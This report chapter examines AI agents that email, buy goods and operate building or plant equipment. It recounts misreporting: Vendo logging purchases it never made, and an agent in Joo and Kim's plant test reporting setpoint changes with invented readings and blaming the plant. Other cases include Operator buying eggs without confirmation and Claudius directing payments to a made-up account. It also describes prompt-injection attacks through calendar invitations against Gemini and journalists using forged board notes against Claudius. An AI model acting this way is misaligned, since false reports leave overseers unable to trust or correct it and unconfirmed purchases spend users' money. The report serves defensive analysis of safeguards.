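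Some reports are much weaker. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) relays a user's unverified claim that ChatGPT wrote to the FBI from their Gmail account. If true, the incident would resemble the false police tip. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reports that, in a July 2026 safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent contacted real people without being asked and sent some of them harmful files. The testers had switched off the models' safety filters, so the result is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do this.

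### Hostile calendar invitations

A calendar also lets strangers put text in front of an agent. Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them an invitation, and an agent that checks the day's meetings will read it. Putting instructions for the agent in an invitation is a form of prompt injection, and it works even if the agent can only read the calendar.

Nassi and colleagues tested such attacks on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant. They used their own accounts and homes, and planted instructions in emails, invitations and shared documents. The attack began when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. In 14 scenarios, they showed that an outsider could make the assistant:

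- delete calendar events, send spam and show the user offensive or false content
- leak the user's emails and meetings
- reveal the user's location or start streaming video of them
- open the windows, switch on the boiler and control other devices in the user's home

The assistant could read the calendar and control the windows, so the calendar itself needed no connection to the windows. Giving an agent read access to a calendar can therefore make its existing actuators more dangerous, even though it adds no new ones.

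The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it now asked users to confirm more sensitive actions, handled web addresses more strictly, and used programs trained to detect prompt injection. It called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed all 14 working on its products.

Nassi and colleagues rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and estimated that protective measures could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. These ratings use the researchers' own scale and don't measure how often attacks succeed. Of Google's fixes, asking users to confirm actions is probably the most reliable against a new kind of attack, because it can work even when the software fails to recognise the hostile text, but it depends on users reading what they approve.

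### One wrong meeting time, two audiences

Suppose a company that manages blocks of flats schedules an online briefing about heating charges for 4 p.m., but its agent sends a message giving the time as 3 p.m. Someone notices a few hours later and sends a correction. The table compares the cost of this mistake when the message goes to 12 colleagues and when it goes to 4,000 customers. All the figures are assumed, including the value of everyone's time, which is set at $1 a minute.

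| Cost | 12 colleagues | 4,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking the correction | $8 | $60 |
| Reading the correction | $12 (one minute each) | $1,000 (2,000 people, half a minute each) |
| Phone calls about it | $0 | $960 (80 calls of six minutes, counting both people's time) |
| Joining an hour early | $120 (two people) | $7,200 (120 people) |
| Total | $140 | $9,220 |

The customer mailing costs about 66 times as much, although the agent made the same mistake and called the same tool once in each case. An expected-loss table with a single row for email would hide this difference, so messages to colleagues and mailings to customers need separate rows.

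If 0.2% of messages contain such an error, the expected loss is 28 cents for each message to colleagues and $18.44 for each customer mailing. A one-minute check of a message to colleagues costs $1, so it isn't worth doing. A five-minute check of a customer mailing costs $5 and is worth doing if it catches more than about 27% of the errors.

That result depends on counting the customers' time. The company loses only $540 from a wrong mailing, for writing the correction and answering the phone. If it counted only that money, its expected loss would be $1.08 per mailing, and it would conclude that spending $5 to check each one was a waste.

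## Agents that buy things

When an agent makes a wrong purchase, it spends the buyer's money, whereas a wrong email mostly wastes its readers' time. How much the buyer recovers depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake and what the seller will take back.

### The steps of a purchase

An agent that buys something chooses a product and a seller, places the order, authorises the payment, keeps track of the delivery and, if something is wrong, arranges a return. Each step allows different mistakes:

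| Step | What the agent does | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Compares products and sellers | Wrong item; dishonest or overpriced seller |
| Ordering | Enters the quantity, unit and address | Cases instead of single items; an old address; the same order twice |
| Authorising payment | Presents a card or account | Pays without permission; pays the wrong party |
| Delivery | Records what has arrived | Records goods that never came; misses goods that did come and reorders them |
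| Return | Cancels the order or sends goods back | Misses the deadline; returns the wrong goods |

A unit error is hard to spot because the number looks right. If a manager asks for 40 air filters and the agent orders 40 cases of them, "40" appears in both the request and the order.

An agent can place the same order twice if the connection drops after the shop accepts the order but before the confirmation reaches the agent. Many payment interfaces let the buyer attach a unique reference to each order, so the seller's software can detect a repeat. An agent clicking through a shop's website usually has no such reference, so it needs to check the order history before trying again.

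An agent's mistakes get more expensive to correct as a purchase proceeds. Changing the selection costs nothing before the agent places the order, and cancelling is often free until the goods ship. After that, the buyer may have to pay return postage and a restocking fee, and many sellers won't take back food or custom-made goods.

### Consumer shopping agents and company purchasing systems

A consumer shopping agent buys from ordinary shops, usually with a saved card. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* gives the example of Amazon's Alexa for Shopping, which can buy things for users who allow it to. In September 2025, OpenAI announced a similar service, Instant Checkout, for purchases inside ChatGPT.

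Companies usually buy in more stages. Someone raises a purchase order with an approved supplier, software checks it against a budget, and the accounts department pays the invoice weeks later, after comparing it with the order and the delivery note. This leaves time to catch some errors before any money moves, although the order may already bind the company. But the comparison can't catch a mistake in the order itself, because if an agent orders 40 cases by mistake and the supplier delivers and invoices 40, all three documents match.

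An agent with a browser and a company card can avoid these stages by shopping as a consumer would. Some products now give agents much broader access. In September 2026 Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, opened a waiting list for Pion, its software for running a company with agents. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that Pion's agents can use email, phone, banking and a browser.

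### The Washington Post columnist's eggs

In February 2025, Washington Post technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that controlled a web browser, to find cheap eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, without asking him. Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before buying anything, and OpenAI acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

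The investor who received 72 eggs may have checked out the cart himself, but Fowler had no chance to stop his own order. Fowler had asked the agent only to search, which it could have done without access to an account with a saved card.

### Project Vend

The best-documented trials of buying agents began in spring 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Its orders went to Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

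Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a shop run by an AI agent, Claudius, lost money. It traces the steepest drop to metal cubes, which became a craze after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten one. Claudius bought a lot of them and sold them for less than they had cost, because it had quoted prices without doing any research. A check for wrong items or quantities would not have caught the mistake, since Claudius had bought what it meant to buy.

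Claudius also gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

Results improved in the second phase. Anthropic's follow-up, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by December, when Claudius was running shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic had switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and given it an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost and a way to collect payment before ordering.

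Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the evidence can't separate the effect of the procedure from that of the better models. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts.

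A second agent, added as chief executive to impose discipline, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

Claudius still could not make payments, so it had to go to a person before every purchase. The better results therefore came from an agent and a human checker together.

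Claudius and its chief executive were ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The contract was worth only $260, so no reasonable spending cap would have blocked it.

### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

Anthropic also put Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists took part. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), which summarises the Journal's account, reports that the journalists twice persuaded the agent to cut every price to zero. They did this first by getting it to embrace its "communist roots", and later by showing it forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended its AI supervisor's authority.

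Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. All of them arrived, and the journalists got them for free. The machine ended more than $1,000 in the red.

The journalists were trying to break the system, so their success doesn't show how much an agent would lose with ordinary customers. But anyone who sells to a purchasing agent has a financial reason to try the same tricks. The free stock also shows that an agent can lose money through a tool that doesn't buy anything. A checkout program that rejected prices below cost would have stopped Claudius from giving the stock away, whatever the journalists told it.

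A later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, was harder to fool. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune asked it to buy supplies and tried to make it misbehave. Vendo refused to buy firearms and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

But Vendo had trouble with the number of requests. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases that it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. The goods arrived just in time. False purchase records are dangerous because people stop looking for the missing goods, and anyone who notices they are missing may order them twice.

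Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Lichtenberg that an agent does very well with one task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. He also doubted that people could now run the office vending business much better than the agent does. Petersson has a commercial interest in that judgement, but it is consistent with the improvement Anthropic measured.

### Andon Labs' shops in 2026

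In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and put an agent named Luna in charge of it. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a $100,000 budget, a company card, a phone number and email, according to Ryan in *Will AI Store Managers Be Better Than Human Ones?* Within weeks, Luna had ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026).

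By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a sunny afternoon and its sales far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter also said that people still had to approve Luna's decisions. A poor choice of stock probably explains some of the loss, but the figures don't separate that part from the shop's other costs.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened the same month, supplies more detail about buying. Its agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of about $21,000. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* lists what went wrong in the first two weeks:

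- Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.
- It missed the main wholesaler's order deadline five times and had to use an expensive grocery delivery service. One delivery came at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in on his day off.
- It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested a high-speed oven, in which they expected the eggs to explode.
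- It bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves.

It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to an Andon Labs post quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. The baristas displayed the odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

Andon Labs blamed the oversized orders on the model's limited context window. Hanna Petersson, who works there, said the agent "completely forgets" an old order once it drops out of the window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). If so, a larger context window would help, as would a purchasing tool that shows current stock and open orders before it accepts a new one. Forgetting doesn't explain the eggs, because an agent that remembered every order could still fail to ask whether the kitchen had a stove.

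By early May the café had taken more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to the Associated Press report in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Landymore blames needless supplies for the shrinking budget, but he also reports that Andon Labs hoped the cause was setup costs. Setup costs seem more likely, since napkins and gloves are cheap and the wasted delivery fees came to less than 1% of the money spent. In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days Mona's running costs matched or exceeded its revenue, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

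Failing to buy something also costs money. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. A company that makes purchasing slower or stricter may get fewer excess orders but more late ones.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* has AI models think up and run their own online businesses. In December 2026, all 15 businesses it listed were losing money, with losses of $18 to $503 each, and they had made 12 sales in total. Many new businesses lose money at first, so the losses are weak evidence that the agents made bad purchases. They do suggest that giving an agent the ability to spend money doesn't yet make it good at running a profitable business.

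### Controlled studies of buying agents

The shop trials show which mistakes can happen, but each involved one agent in unusual circumstances. Controlled studies can change one detail at a time and measure how it affects a model's choices.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) asked models to pick one of eight products, shown in two rows of four, in an imitation online shop. The test covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. When the shopper named a budget, colour or brand, the newest models almost always picked a product that matched.

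The models did worse when they had to notice a better offer themselves. When one of eight otherwise identical listings was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. When one product had a rating 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. Larger differences in price or rating led to fewer errors.

The position of a product on the page also mattered. Allouah and colleagues created 500 random arrangements for each kind of product, varying the positions, prices, ratings and labels. They then estimated a score U for each product, which adds up the effects of these features, and assumed that the probability of choosing a product is proportional to e^U. For GPT-4.1, being in the top row added 1.045 to the score compared with the bottom row, and being in the first column added 1.122 compared with the fourth. If all eight products were otherwise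 equal, it would choose the top-left one

e^(1.045 + 1.122) ≈ 8.7

times as often as the bottom-right one. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference, and the bias remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of data.

Sellers can take advantage of these habits. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite a product's description to attract AI buyers, the product's share of sales rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments.

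Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched, asked questions and paid, and sellers' agents answered them. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the best possible deals, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, so replying quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as making a better offer.

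All these models are at least a year old, and the results may not hold for their successors. A single update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

A poor choice of product or supplier also tends to cost much less than a mistake in the order. Suppose a company places 500 orders a year averaging $480, or $240,000 in total. If its agent paid 1% too much every time, the company would lose $2,400 a year. Confusing items with cases in a single order can cost several times as much. Companies can avoid many poor choices by naming the product and supplier themselves, because the models were best at following such instructions.

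### Why a cap on each order is not enough

Suppose the manager wants 40 air filters at $12 each, or $480 in total. The agent instead orders 40 cases of 24, which is 960 filters for $11,520. If the purchasing tool rejects any order above $1,000, it will block this one before any money is spent.

The same cap allows a mistaken order for $900. If the agent repeats that order every day for 30 days, it spends $27,000, more than twice what the cap saved. Small orders can cause large losses much sooner when software repeats them rapidly. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in under an hour because faulty software kept sending orders.

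The company therefore also needs a cumulative cap, which limits total spending over a period. With a limit of $3,000 in any 30 days, the first three $900 orders go through and the fourth fails, so the agent spends $2,700. In general, if an agent can place n orders before anyone notices, with a cap of c on each order and a cumulative cap of C, the most it can spend is

the smaller of n × c and C

For 30 orders, a $1,000 cap on each and a $3,000 cumulative cap, the maximum falls from $30,000 to $3,000.

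If the cumulative cap resets on the first of each month, the agent can spend $2,700 in the last three days of June and another $2,700 in the first three days of July. If five agents each have their own $3,000 limit, the company can lose $15,000. The cap should count orders across all shops and cards, or the agent can exceed it by switching between them. A cumulative cap also catches an agent that splits a large payment into permitted amounts, as the models did in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

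Neither cap catches a unit error on cheap goods. If packs of napkins cost 50 cents each, 40 cases of 24 packs cost $480, the same as the correct order of filters, but the manager gets 960 packs instead of 40. To catch this, the purchasing tool has to compare the quantity with previous orders or the storage space. Such a check might have stopped Mona's order of 6,000 napkins.

A cap can also block a legitimate order. Once the mistaken $900 orders have used up the monthly allowance, the agent can't buy the filters the building needs. The tool should therefore notify a person when it blocks an order, and someone should be able to approve a legitimate exception.

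### Who pays for an unwanted purchase

At present, the buyer usually pays for an agent's mistaken purchases. Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks, told Kiplinger that if you authorise an AI to act, "the banks view it as your responsibility". Kiplinger compares the agent to someone you have lent your card to. It reported in November 2026 that American Express was the only credit card provider to offer protection against an agent's incorrect purchases.

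US rules give the customer limited help. Federal law caps the loss from unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. For debit cards and bank accounts, Regulation E sets the same limit if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days, and higher limits after that. Under both rules, a payment counts as unauthorised only if somebody without authority made it and the customer got no benefit. Under Regulation E, payments by a person to whom the customer gave the card or login generally don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

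These rules don't mention AI agents, so courts will have to decide how they apply. The customer bears the loss if an agent is treated like a person with a borrowed card, and probably also if it is treated as the customer's own tool, since the customer then made the payment. The customer has a stronger claim if the purchase resulted from a prompt injection, because a stranger without authority arguably caused it. Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, so a company can't rely on it.

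Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a person cancel a mistaken order placed through a seller's automated system if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must also report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. This rule suits someone who types 400 instead of 40, but it is unclear whether it covers a mistake by the buyer's own agent. Most shops also show a confirmation page, which gives a chance to correct the order even if the agent clicks past it.

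Consumers in the European Union and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so they can undo a mistaken purchase whether a person or an agent made it. The right doesn't cover perishable or custom-made goods, or purchases by companies.

Proving what happened can be as difficult as deciding who is liable. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a Fortune article by the researcher Aashis Luitel, describes a hypothetical customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The shop has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The customer may have given the agent permission to use the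 shop weeks earlier, and the shop cannot see that the new instruction was different.

### What signed mandates can settle

Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to make that connection. Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. The protocol uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. In the original design, there were three:

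- An intent mandate records what the user wants and the limits on the purchase, such as a maximum price. It lets an agent buy later, when the user isn't present.
- A cart mandate records the exact items and price that the user approved.
- A payment mandate tells the bank and the card network that an agent is involved and whether the user was present.

A digital signature makes later changes to a record detectable, so in a dispute the bank and the shop can rely on the same evidence instead of their own separate records.

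Google and its payment partners argue that this should reduce disputes. A shop can show that the customer approved the purchase, so it has less reason to fear customers blaming their agents to get their money back. If the agent tries to exceed its mandate, the shop or the bank can refuse the payment before a dispute arises. This argument works well for purchases with limits that are easy to check, such as a maximum price or an approved seller.

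Mandates protect the user less when the agent has misunderstood the request. Suppose the manager asks for 40 filters and signs an intent mandate for "40 filters, up to $600". An order for 40 cases would clearly exceed that mandate, so she could show that the agent had no authority to place the order. But if the agent shows her a cart with 40 cases for $11,520 and she signs without reading it, the cart mandate proves that she approved the mistake. Buyers may dispute fewer of these orders because they know they would lose, which helps the shop and the bank but not the manager.

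Proof of an agent's authority also doesn't determine who should pay when the agent exceeds it. The shop may have delivered the goods in good faith, the agent's provider may exclude liability in its terms, and the bank may have processed the payment correctly. Contracts, card rules and courts have to divide the loss among the parties.

Six major banks have warned that shopping agents create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*, September 2026). Signed mandates can't remove all of the fraud risk, because a thief who takes over a customer's account or device may be able to sign one too.

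In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. The bill would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user gave an agent authority. But Luitel points out that it would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and payment service's records, which is the evidence the shirt buyer lacks.

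Until the law is clearer, a company should assume that it will pay for its agent's mistakes. Kiplinger reports Painter's advice to give the agent a separate account with a limited balance. For a company, such an account also caps the agent's total spending, if it has no overdraft and doesn't refill automatically.

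## Agents that operate industrial and building equipment

A wrong command to a machine can injure people, and nothing limits that harm the way a balance limits what a purchasing agent with its own account can spend. Plants and buildings therefore have several layers of control, and the risk from an agent depends mainly on which layer it can change.

### How a plant is controlled

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) uses "operational technology" for programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The term covers the systems that run refineries and power grids, as well as those that control heating and door locks in ordinary buildings.

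The hot-water tank in the block of 200 flats has the same layers on a small scale. A sensor measures the water temperature. A controller compares the reading with a target of 60 °C, called the setpoint, and switches the heater on or off. The sensor then measures the result, which completes the control loop. Engineers call the heater an actuator, a term that also covers valves and motors. For an agent, the actuator is the tool that sends the command.

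In a factory, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats a short program continuously. Supervisory software collects readings from the controllers, shows them on operators' screens and sends the controllers new setpoints. Operators respond to alarms and can take manual control. NIST says that control loops repeat every few milliseconds to every few minutes, and that people can't reliably keep up with some of them.

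A dangerous process also needs a separate safety system. Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017) lists its parts as sensors, logic that determines whether to act, and final elements such as shut-off valves. In the hot-water tank, a second thermostat cuts the heater's power at 90 °C even if the controller is still signalling for heat. This interlock has its own sensor and switch, so a fault in the controller doesn't disable it.

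Language models are usually used far from these layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, places them mainly in business systems, sometimes working on data copied out of the plant. Companies typically use predictive models closer to the machines, for example to spot signs of wear. An agent that can change setpoints therefore works where language models are still unusual.

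### Advice, setpoints, code and safety limits

The table shows how an error with the hot-water tank changes as the agent gains access.

| What the agent can do | Example of an error | What can still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Recommends 40 °C to save energy | An engineer who knows why the target is 60 °C |
| Change a setpoint | Sets the target to 40 °C | A minimum value fixed in the controller |
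| Rewrite controller code | Leaves the heater on when the sensor fails | The thermostat that cuts the power at 90 °C |
| Alter safety limits | Raises the cut-off from 90 °C to 120 °C | A mechanical pressure-relief valve |

Lukewarm water lets Legionella bacteria multiply, so 40 °C could make residents ill. The thermostat would not react, because it guards only against overheating.

An agent that only advises needs only read access. Its advice can still do harm if an engineer can't tell it is wrong, and CISA warns that false alarms can distract operators and lead them to make mistakes.

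With access to setpoints, the agent chooses the target while the controller handles the rapid adjustments. Some agents can also tune the controller, which means changing how strongly it reacts. Many controllers use the PID formula:

output = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × rate of change of the error

The error is the gap between the setpoint and the reading, and Kp, Ki and Kd are the numbers to tune. If Kp is too high, the controller overcorrects and the temperature keeps swinging instead of settling. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) reports that a small language model usually chose acceptable numbers on its first try for simulated processes. It adds that this "does not establish plant readiness", because the test left out sensor noise, the limits of real valves and differences between the simulation and the plant.

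Controller code is harder to get right than most software. *AI Control Scientist* (2026) explains that it must obey physical laws, keep the loop stable and respect safety constraints, as well as run without errors. A program could pass ordinary software tests and still make a valve swing back and forth. A coding mistake stays in the controller after the agent has finished and takes effect every time the program repeats. NIST advises keeping the key switches on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. On many controllers, that position blocks remote changes to the program.

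Access to safety limits is the most dangerous of the four, because the agent can then weaken the protection against its other mistakes.

### Delays, faulty sensors and unusual states

Physical equipment often responds slowly. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested agents on a Korean air-handling plant whose test chamber takes about three hours to complete 63% of a temperature change, a period called its time constant. After ten minutes, the chamber has completed only about 5% of the change. An agent that expected a faster response might raise the setpoint repeatedly, and the chamber would overheat hours later.

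The agent can also be too slow for the equipment. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, connected language models to two small laboratory heaters. A decision took 34 seconds on average, and once took 73. The heaters stayed on in the meantime, so the temperatures in the model's prompt were out of date by the time it replied.

Readings from a faulty sensor look like any others. The operators of the Korean plant know that its relative humidity sensors are unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly runs, and that one dew-point sensor reads too high. In one past incident, a humidity reading stuck at 0% set off a series of shutdowns. An experienced operator might distrust such a reading, but an agent has to be told which sensors are unreliable.

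Readings can mean something different during start-up and maintenance than during production. Zero flow in a pipe suggests a fault during production, but it is normal when a technician has drained the pipe to repair it. An agent that responds by starting the pump could injure the technician. Automatic controls can also stop a machine when there is no fault. Joo and Kim asked models to explain two unscheduled stops of a drying unit. The unit's automatic control had caused both, although a fault was the tempting explanation. An agent that tried to correct the supposed fault would have been working against that control.

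Some commands are within the permitted range but unsafe in the equipment's current state. A chemical reactor may run safely at a certain feed rate for months, until deposits build up on its cooling surface. The same feed rate then releases more heat than the cooling can remove. A check based only on the permitted range would still accept the command, because it doesn't account for the change in the reactor.

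### Fault handling in simulated plants

Most of the published experiments used simulators. In *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants*, Gill, Vyas and colleagues (2025) simulated four tanks for mixing liquids, where the agent had to raise the pump's power to overcome a clogged pipe. GPT-4o took all 15 expected actions when it received a plain-text description of the plant. Given the same information as simulation code, it took 12 and failed three times to adjust the pump.

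Before each action took effect, a program tried it in a second simulation and checked the result. If the action failed the check, a language model suggested a new one. But once the retries run out, the published procedure sends the last action to the plant even if it failed the check. According to another part of the paper, a safety system should take over at that point. This did no harm in a simulator, but if a company copied the procedure, its check could only delay a bad command.

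In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) corrected this with a later design that hands control to a fixed fallback if no proposal passes. They tested it on the simulated mixing tanks and on a simulated reactor that needs constant cooling, running each fault ten times with each model. The table shows how many runs succeeded without the fallback.

| Simulated fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
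|---|---|---|
| Tanks: failed pump | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: weak pump | 10 | 5 |
| Tanks: clogged pipe | 10 | 10 |
| Tanks: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Tanks: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: deposits on the cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weak pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck almost closed | 10 | 4 |

When the mixing tanks had a weak pump, GPT-4o-mini switched on everything it should have, but it often also switched on the damaged main pump. Of its 184 commands to switch something on, 71 were wrong. When the cooling valve was stuck, none of the runs that needed a correction succeeded, however often the software reported what was wrong. Retrying therefore helped with occasional mistakes but not when the model repeatedly misidentified the fault.

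Both models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But even ten successes out of ten are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. The tests were also easier than the job would be in a factory, because monitoring software told the agent which fault had occurred and the simulator already contained a model of that fault. As Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, a simulator can't check a response to a fault that nobody has modelled. With the better model, runs averaged 33 seconds for the tanks and 52 seconds for the reactor, which is fast enough for many slow processes but too slow where a controller has to react within milliseconds.

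### Language models controlling real equipment

Vyas and Mercangöz moved from simulation to hardware, using small desktop heaters. The controller had to hold the heaters' average temperature steady while a fan cooled one of them. GPT-3.5 was off by 1.03 degrees on average, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. In a simulated version, the average errors were 0.62 degrees for GPT-3.5, 0.82 for the newer GPT-4o and 0.21 for the PID controller.

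The paper calls the two kinds of controller similar, but in the simulator the best language model's error was about three times as large. The models made basic mistakes in physics, such as giving both heaters equal power when one was already hotter. In one set of predictions, the model ignored heat loss or oversimplified the calculation, and its result was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. For a job like this, the PID formula is more accurate, faster and almost free to run.

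Other projects have used language models where the instructions are harder to reduce to a formula. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) tried them as controllers in a physical greenhouse testbed, some with access to a database or to predictions. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) uses a small model to turn written requirements into control actions, and a separate program checks each action. The paper favors a small model because cloud services respond at varying speeds and companies may not want plant data to leave the site.

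Joo and Kim's test setup came closest to a working plant. It dries air for the kind of low-humidity rooms that some industries need. It uses commercial machines run by a programmable logic controller, and several research groups use it every day. In 14 runs, an agent had to raise either the chamber's dew point (a measure of moisture) or its temperature, and could change only one setpoint.

A fixed program checked each command before it reached the PLC. It confirmed that the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, that the value was in range and that no person had recently made a change. It also limited the size of each change and the total change, and required a wait between changes. It then wrote the new value, read it back and recorded the command.

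The agents reached the target range in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command. In one of the two failed temperature runs, the agent issued no command for three hours. In the other, the agent used up its total allowance and kept asking for more, so the software refused five commands in a row and then ended the run.

The program refused 25 of 61 commands, or 41%. Fifteen named a setpoint that the agent wasn't allowed to change, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one made too large a change in a single step. The refusal rate doesn't measure how often commands were dangerous, because the agents hadn't been told which setpoint they could use and had to find out from the refusals. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's instructions recommend adjusting together with the supply-air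 temperature. The agents were often following reasonable advice, and without the check their commands would have gone through.

The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the equipment. In at least four runs, an agent reported setpoint changes that it hadn't made. One issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it blamed the plant. An operator who relied on these messages might have looked for a fault in working equipment.

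Joo and Kim also gave four models problems based on the plant's records. A written description of the plant raised the share of answers that avoided the most tempting misreading from 60.5% to 80.2%. When the lessons of past incidents were in a searchable journal, the models searched it in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials, but they used the lessons when the researchers put them in the prompt. Factory operators therefore can't assume that an agent with access to maintenance records will read them.

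These results are encouraging for slow, limited adjustments to one setpoint. The test chamber had no production to spoil, the target was a temperature rise of only 0.6 °C, and the software restored the original setting after every run. A factory has many processes that affect one another, and an agent there might run for years.

### Learned controllers in data centres and chemical plants

AI already controls some working equipment, but the best-known examples are not language-model agents. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling in a Google data centre by 40%. At first people carried out the system's recommendations, but by 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible settings and chose those expected to use the least energy within safety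 limits. The data centre's control system checked the settings before applying them, and operators could take over at any time.

In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that an AI controller had run a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The plant adopted the controller for regular use the following year.

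Controllers like these take in a fixed set of measurements and return a fixed set of settings. They can choose a bad setting, but they can't misread a contractor's note or try a different tool. They also need a lot of training for each plant, usually in a simulator. In *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry*, Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues (2026) point out that a simulator never matches reality perfectly, so a robot arm that works flawlessly in simulation may misjudge its grip on a factory floor. A language-model agent can start with much less training and can use written instructions, but it can fail in many more ways. The success of Google's cooling system is therefore weak evidence that an agent could safely do the same job.

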